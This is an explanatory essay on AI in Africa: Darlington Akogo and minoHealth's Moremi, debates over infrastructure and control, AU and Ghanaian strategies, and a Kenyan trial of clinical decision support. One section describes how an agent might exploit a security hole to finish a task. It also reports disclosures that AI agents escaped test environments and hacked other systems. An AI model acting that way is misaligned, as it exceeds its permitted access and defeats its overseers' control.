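Meka's other figures concern who can use AI as well as who can build it. He writes that about 600 million Africans have no electricity and only about 40% are online. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 2% of its data-centre capacity. A clinic without a connection can't upload an X-ray to minoHealth's platform. KaraAgro's cashew program avoids much of this problem because it runs mostly offline.

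African data often travels to Europe or the United States and back because there are so few data centres nearby. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* that this is slower and more expensive, and puts health records under foreign jurisdiction. minoHealth stores its Moremi reports in Frankfurt with DigitalOcean, an American cloud company. A hospital could reasonably ask where its patients' scans go, since the location of the reports doesn't show this.

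### Is Africa ready, and for what?

Meka concludes from these shortages that Africa isn't ready for the AI era. He argues that the profits from AI go to whoever controls the data, compute, models and talent, so a continent that mostly uses foreign platforms will lose much of the gain to licence and cloud fees. He wants African countries to build control in six areas, from electricity to skilled people and institutions.

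Osman Siddiqi, who runs the company Acclimate, replied on the same site in 2026 with *Africa's Ambitious Machines*. He accepts that the shortages are real but thinks Meka has compared the wrong things. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If people had only the word "vehicle", they would argue hopelessly about whether vehicles harm the environment, because some would be thinking of motorbikes and others of aircraft. A program that recognises crop disease and a giant chatbot are both called AI, but a country with 2,000 GPUs can easily build the first.

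Siddiqi's examples are mixed evidence for African-built AI. Makerere University built its own algorithms for diagnosing malaria from blood smears, with accuracy close to a specialist's, which supports Akogo well. But Siddiqi also counts CAD4TB, the imported TB program that did well in Zambia, and a famine-warning network he calls a global effort. These two examples show Africans using AI well rather than building it.

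The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Meka would let countries rent foreign compute under local rules while they build their own. Siddiqi supports work on all six areas but rejects the idea that Africans must finish that work before AI can do them much good.

Both essays give reasons to doubt Akogo's forecast that Africa will be a dominant force in AI by 2028. Meka thinks the foundations are missing. He also doubts that a young population is an advantage in itself, since automation threatens the entry-level jobs young people would take. Siddiqi calls the race to build the largest models "unwinnable" for Africa and beside the point.

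Siddiqi is more hopeful. He likens many developing countries to China around 2000, behind the leaders but able to gain skill by solving their own problems. He thinks they could sell the results to other places with similar conditions. This is more modest than Akogo's comparison with Chinese manufacturing, and it suits cheap X-ray readings and cashew surveys better than it suits Moremi.

Meka's strongest point is about control, and Akogo agrees with him on it. Siddiqi's best answer is that training and running models has become far cheaper since 2022, which makes it much more practical to adapt an existing model to a local language or crop. That helps a company like minoHealth build on foreign models, but it gives the company no more say over how developers make those models or what terms they set for using them.

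## Who should control AI, and what does Akogo think could go wrong?

Akogo gave his fullest known account of the dangers of AI in June 2022, when Kanterian interviewed him after the conference in Cannes. He said automation could create "a utopia or a dystopia". In his view, AI could bring abundance, solve humanity's great problems and let everyone live well, or it could worsen inequality and people could abuse it to build autonomous weapons. He thought the outcome depended on what people did now, and called for stronger global standards, regulation and ethics.

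He worried much less about AI escaping human control. Kanterian raised Elon Musk's fear that machines could become more intelligent than humans and start acting without them. Akogo replied that AI, today or in the future, doesn't have the consciousness "to act on its own without input", and that most arguments about AI dominance come from science fiction. He said conscious AI might be decades away, and if it turned out badly, people would have to defend themselves as they would against hostile aliens. He thought the realistic danger was people abusing AI, intentionally or not.

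### Does AI need to be conscious to act on its own?

In the same answer, Akogo usefully distinguished building a system that outperforms people in general intelligence from building a conscious one. But he also treated consciousness as a requirement for independent action, even though a system can act independently without being conscious.

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. A person gives it a task, and the model proposes an action, such as running a command on a computer. Another program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. One instruction can lead to thousands of steps that nobody reviews. If the task is to get a file and the quickest way is through a security hole, the model may propose using it, whether or not the model has any inner experience.

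Something like this has already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account (December 2026) of a Bloomberg report. The European Commission plans to investigate both companies. Akogo could fairly reply that these agents did not act without input, because somebody had given them a task, and that careless testing is a form of unintentional abuse. But if careless testing counts as abuse, the danger he called realistic includes much of what he called science fiction.

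He gave the interview months before ChatGPT came out, when few people had seen an AI agent do anything useful. He doesn't seem to have revised his view in public since. "I believe in tech utopia," he told Ghana Business News in 2023. His lab has done more on misuse, the danger he picked out in 2022. *Can Large Language Models Design Biological Weapons?* (Hattoh, Ayensu and colleagues, 2025), which Akogo co-wrote, reports a dual-use biological risk in the lab's own model and calls for stronger governance and technical safeguards.

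### Standards and strategies

Akogo has also worked on the standards he asked for. He chairs the group on AI for radiology in a programme run by two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization. *Mr. Darlington Akogo*, a biography on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, credits him with leading the development of "global regulations and standards" in the field. The word "regulations" is too strong, because national authorities decide what a hospital may use. Still, an agreed way of testing radiology software would help a small country's regulator, which could ask every vendor for the same evidence. Akogo sells such software, so he has an interest in what the tests require, as does any larger vendor that takes part.

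Akogo's exact role in the African Union's AI strategy is unclear. UNCTAD describes him as chair of a working group on the AI economy that was helping to develop the strategy, but Africa HBS Club's *Darlington Akogo*, a biography for a February 2025 conference at Harvard, credits the group with creating it.

Many other people were involved in drafting the strategy. The Union's development agency gathered experts in Kigali in early 2023 to finish a draft, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023). AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* announced another meeting for the same purpose, to be held in Addis Ababa that August. UNCTAD's summary of Akogo's task matches the agency's description of this draft almost word for word, so he probably worked on it. But the African Union Commission then set up its own working group of member states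 and pan-African organisations. The final text, the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), thanks UNESCO and experts from across the continent. It isn't clear which passages, if any, come from Akogo.

The strategy has a five-year plan. The Union is helping governments write policies to keep AI specialists from leaving and to attract others, according to ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*. It also offers countries technical help under a separate framework for managing and using their own data. EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* reports that 22 of 35 interested countries were receiving this help. The Union looks to partnerships between governments and companies for the kind of investment that compute requires, but this leaves open who would own the chips.

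Ghana launched its own AI strategy on 24 April 2026. President John Mahama presented it as a sign that the country would not remain a passive consumer of new technology, according to *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (Ghana's Ministry of Communications, 2026). The OECD lists eight pillars, including skills, digital infrastructure and data governance. A national AI fund is supposed to grow from 5 billion to 15 billion cedis, according to *President of Ghana launched National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2035* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The notes to Akogo's Unlocking Africa interview list his work on national and continental strategies as a topic but don't specify what he contributed to Ghana's.

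### Who controls AI now?

Neither strategy can force a foreign company to sell chips or keep a model available. A few organisations control the AI models, the chips, much of the data and the terms on which everyone else gets access.

Models are the most open of these. The strongest public ones come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind. So a company in Accra that can afford the hardware can stay nearly up to date without a closed model.

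Control over chips is much more concentrated. The Elephant, which republished Africa Is a Country's 2025 article on the AI race, put Nvidia's share of GPU production at 85%.

Companies and governments can quickly change the terms of access to AI models, for reasons that have little to do with Africa. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause may well be prudent, but a Ghanaian start-up hoping to use the next model has no say in it. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that China had proposed controls on deploying certain models overseas, although it would exempt technology already released as open source.

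Governments use the term "AI sovereignty" to mean a country or region's ability to decide for itself how the AI it depends on is built, run and governed. Some Africans who work on AI safety treat the lack of it as a danger in its own right. At a February 2026 roundtable, the Kenyan ambassador Philip Thigo said the outcomes to avoid include AI that creates dependency or extracts African data while the value goes elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

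Akogo wants both global standards and African strength in AI, and these goals can conflict. In *Africanising generative AI*, Raji (2024) objects to proposals for building safety limits into chips because he thinks they would shut Africans out even further. A rule meant to stop autonomous weapons could also make it harder for a hospital in Kumasi to obtain compute. This is a good reason for governments to include people like Akogo when they write such rules.

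If Africa gains more control over AI, that control could also be concentrated in a few countries. According to an African Union commissioner, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of the continent's funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, leaving less than 17% for Ghana and all the other countries.

### Two critics of dependence

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, made an influential case against dependence on Western technology in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She argues that the companies that supply it are gaining a colonial kind of power over African life, through software and infrastructure instead of armies, while presenting their expansion as help. She also argues that imported systems carry their makers' assumptions and crowd out local products.

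Akogo would probably agree with much of this. But Birhane also questions the purpose of the AI race, criticises Africans who talk about people as a source of data to mine, and distrusts the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. African ownership of a model wouldn't satisfy her if the patients whose scans were used to train it had no say in its use. Akogo is more comfortable with the existing system and mainly wants Africans to have a bigger part in the AI race. His lab takes foreign money, and he advises an alliance of 15 large development agencies on using technology responsibly.

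Francisca Mutapi, who studies infection and immunity at the University of Edinburgh, made a more practical argument in Semafor in May 2026: African institutions should govern, store and process health data themselves. She cites estimates that computers outside Africa handle 70% to 90% of the continent's cloud traffic, and warns that whoever stores and processes health data is often best placed to build the models and set the standards. She accepts foreign partnerships if the terms let African countries share in the value.

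minoHealth would partly meet her test, since it develops its products in Accra but stores Moremi's reports in Frankfurt. The storage may matter less than she suggests. DigitalOcean, which holds the reports, is not an obvious rival in radiology. What it may do with the files depends on its contract and on the law, so a hospital could lose more by signing a careless contract with a local company than by renting a well-protected server in Germany.

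### The case for importing AI now

Horizon1000 is a $50 million programme by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI for 1,000 clinics. It is due to expand from Rwanda to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, wants models trained on the country's own data. Cullinan doesn't say who would own those models.

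The argument for accepting the offer is that patients are ill now. Adegoke reported that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, and that Rwanda has one for every 1,000 people when the recommended number is four. Bill Gates said in July that the health gap would deepen if AI came to Africa only after rich countries had benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). His foundation has since committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, has conceded that AI can't make up for the billions governments have cut from global health, according to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

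A large Kenyan trial offers some evidence on whether such tools help patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI Consult, a program that the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when the officers had the AI.

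Patients didn't clearly do better with the AI. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

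The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Using the model costs about 4 cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the estimate is right, Penda would pay OpenAI about $8 for each failure it avoided, which is good value even for a poor clinic. The true benefit could be zero, but at that price it would be hard to justify waiting years for an African-built language model of similar quality.

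Penda still depends on OpenAI. Its software sends notes without patients' names to OpenAI's service during each visit, according to OpenAI. But Penda designed the alerts and how they fit into a visit, so it could probably switch to an open-weight model if OpenAI's terms became unacceptable. Clinics that buy a complete foreign product would find it harder to switch.

### Does an African owner make AI safer?

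Local ownership makes an AI company easier to hold legally accountable. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority can send an inspector to minoHealth's office, and a patient can sue the company in Accra. Both are much harder with a company in San Francisco.

In remarks quoted by The Elephant, Alex Tsado, a Nigerian who worked on Nvidia's product team, makes the broader argument that people who don't build the AI they use run a high risk of harm from it. But his examples are American hiring tools that might reject women or Black applicants in America. Those applicants would be harmed by tools built in their own country, so his argument supports including a wider range of people on development teams more than it supports national ownership.

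Ownership can also be unclear when AI is built in Africa. Raji describes Awarri, a Nigerian start-up that is building a language model with government support, including public money. It isn't clear who owns the data or the model.

minoHealth's own safety tests show how little an African address guarantees. For *Moremi AI*, the company tested for bias with an American collection of prompts. The racial groups were Asian, African, European and Hispanic Americans, and the test for gender bias compared American actors with American actresses. None of this would reveal whether Moremi treats a Ewe speaker differently from a Twi speaker, which a company in Accra is well placed to check. On a separate test of truthfulness, made up of 817 questions, Moremi scored 59%.

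These limits matter more because minoHealth hopes to build a single system that it believes could eventually outperform humans at most medical tasks, working "agentically and autonomously without much human supervision". For now it describes Moremi as a supporting tool, and clinicians can edit any part of a report before they finalise it. Others want to keep that arrangement permanently, including an expert covered in Whitehead's *‘AI Is Not There to Replace a Physician’* (2026). minoHealth's goal is also in tension with Akogo's 2022 remarks, because his lab now wants to build systems that act largely on their own and doesn't suggest they would need to be conscious.

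The shortage of clinicians creates pressure to let AI work autonomously, however the company labels it, because the places that need AI most may have nobody qualified for it to support. The Global Fund, which pays for TB programmes, has used AI to read X-rays in refugee camps in Chad. Its chief executive, Peter Sands, said there was no alternative because there were no radiologists, Cullinan reported.

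Supervision can still go wrong when a clinician is present. The Kenyan reviewers looked at 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate, but they considered the clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians were still needed, because the program only had the notes. When it flagged a four-month-old's fast heart rate, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard signs of a possible heart defect.

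A system that worked alone would need evidence, from patients like those it will treat, of how often it misses such cases. Someone would also need to keep checking it after it goes into use. Okumu, the Kenyan surgeon, made this second point in the story, which Michigan Public republished from the American broadcaster NPR: "even AI that's approved can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active."
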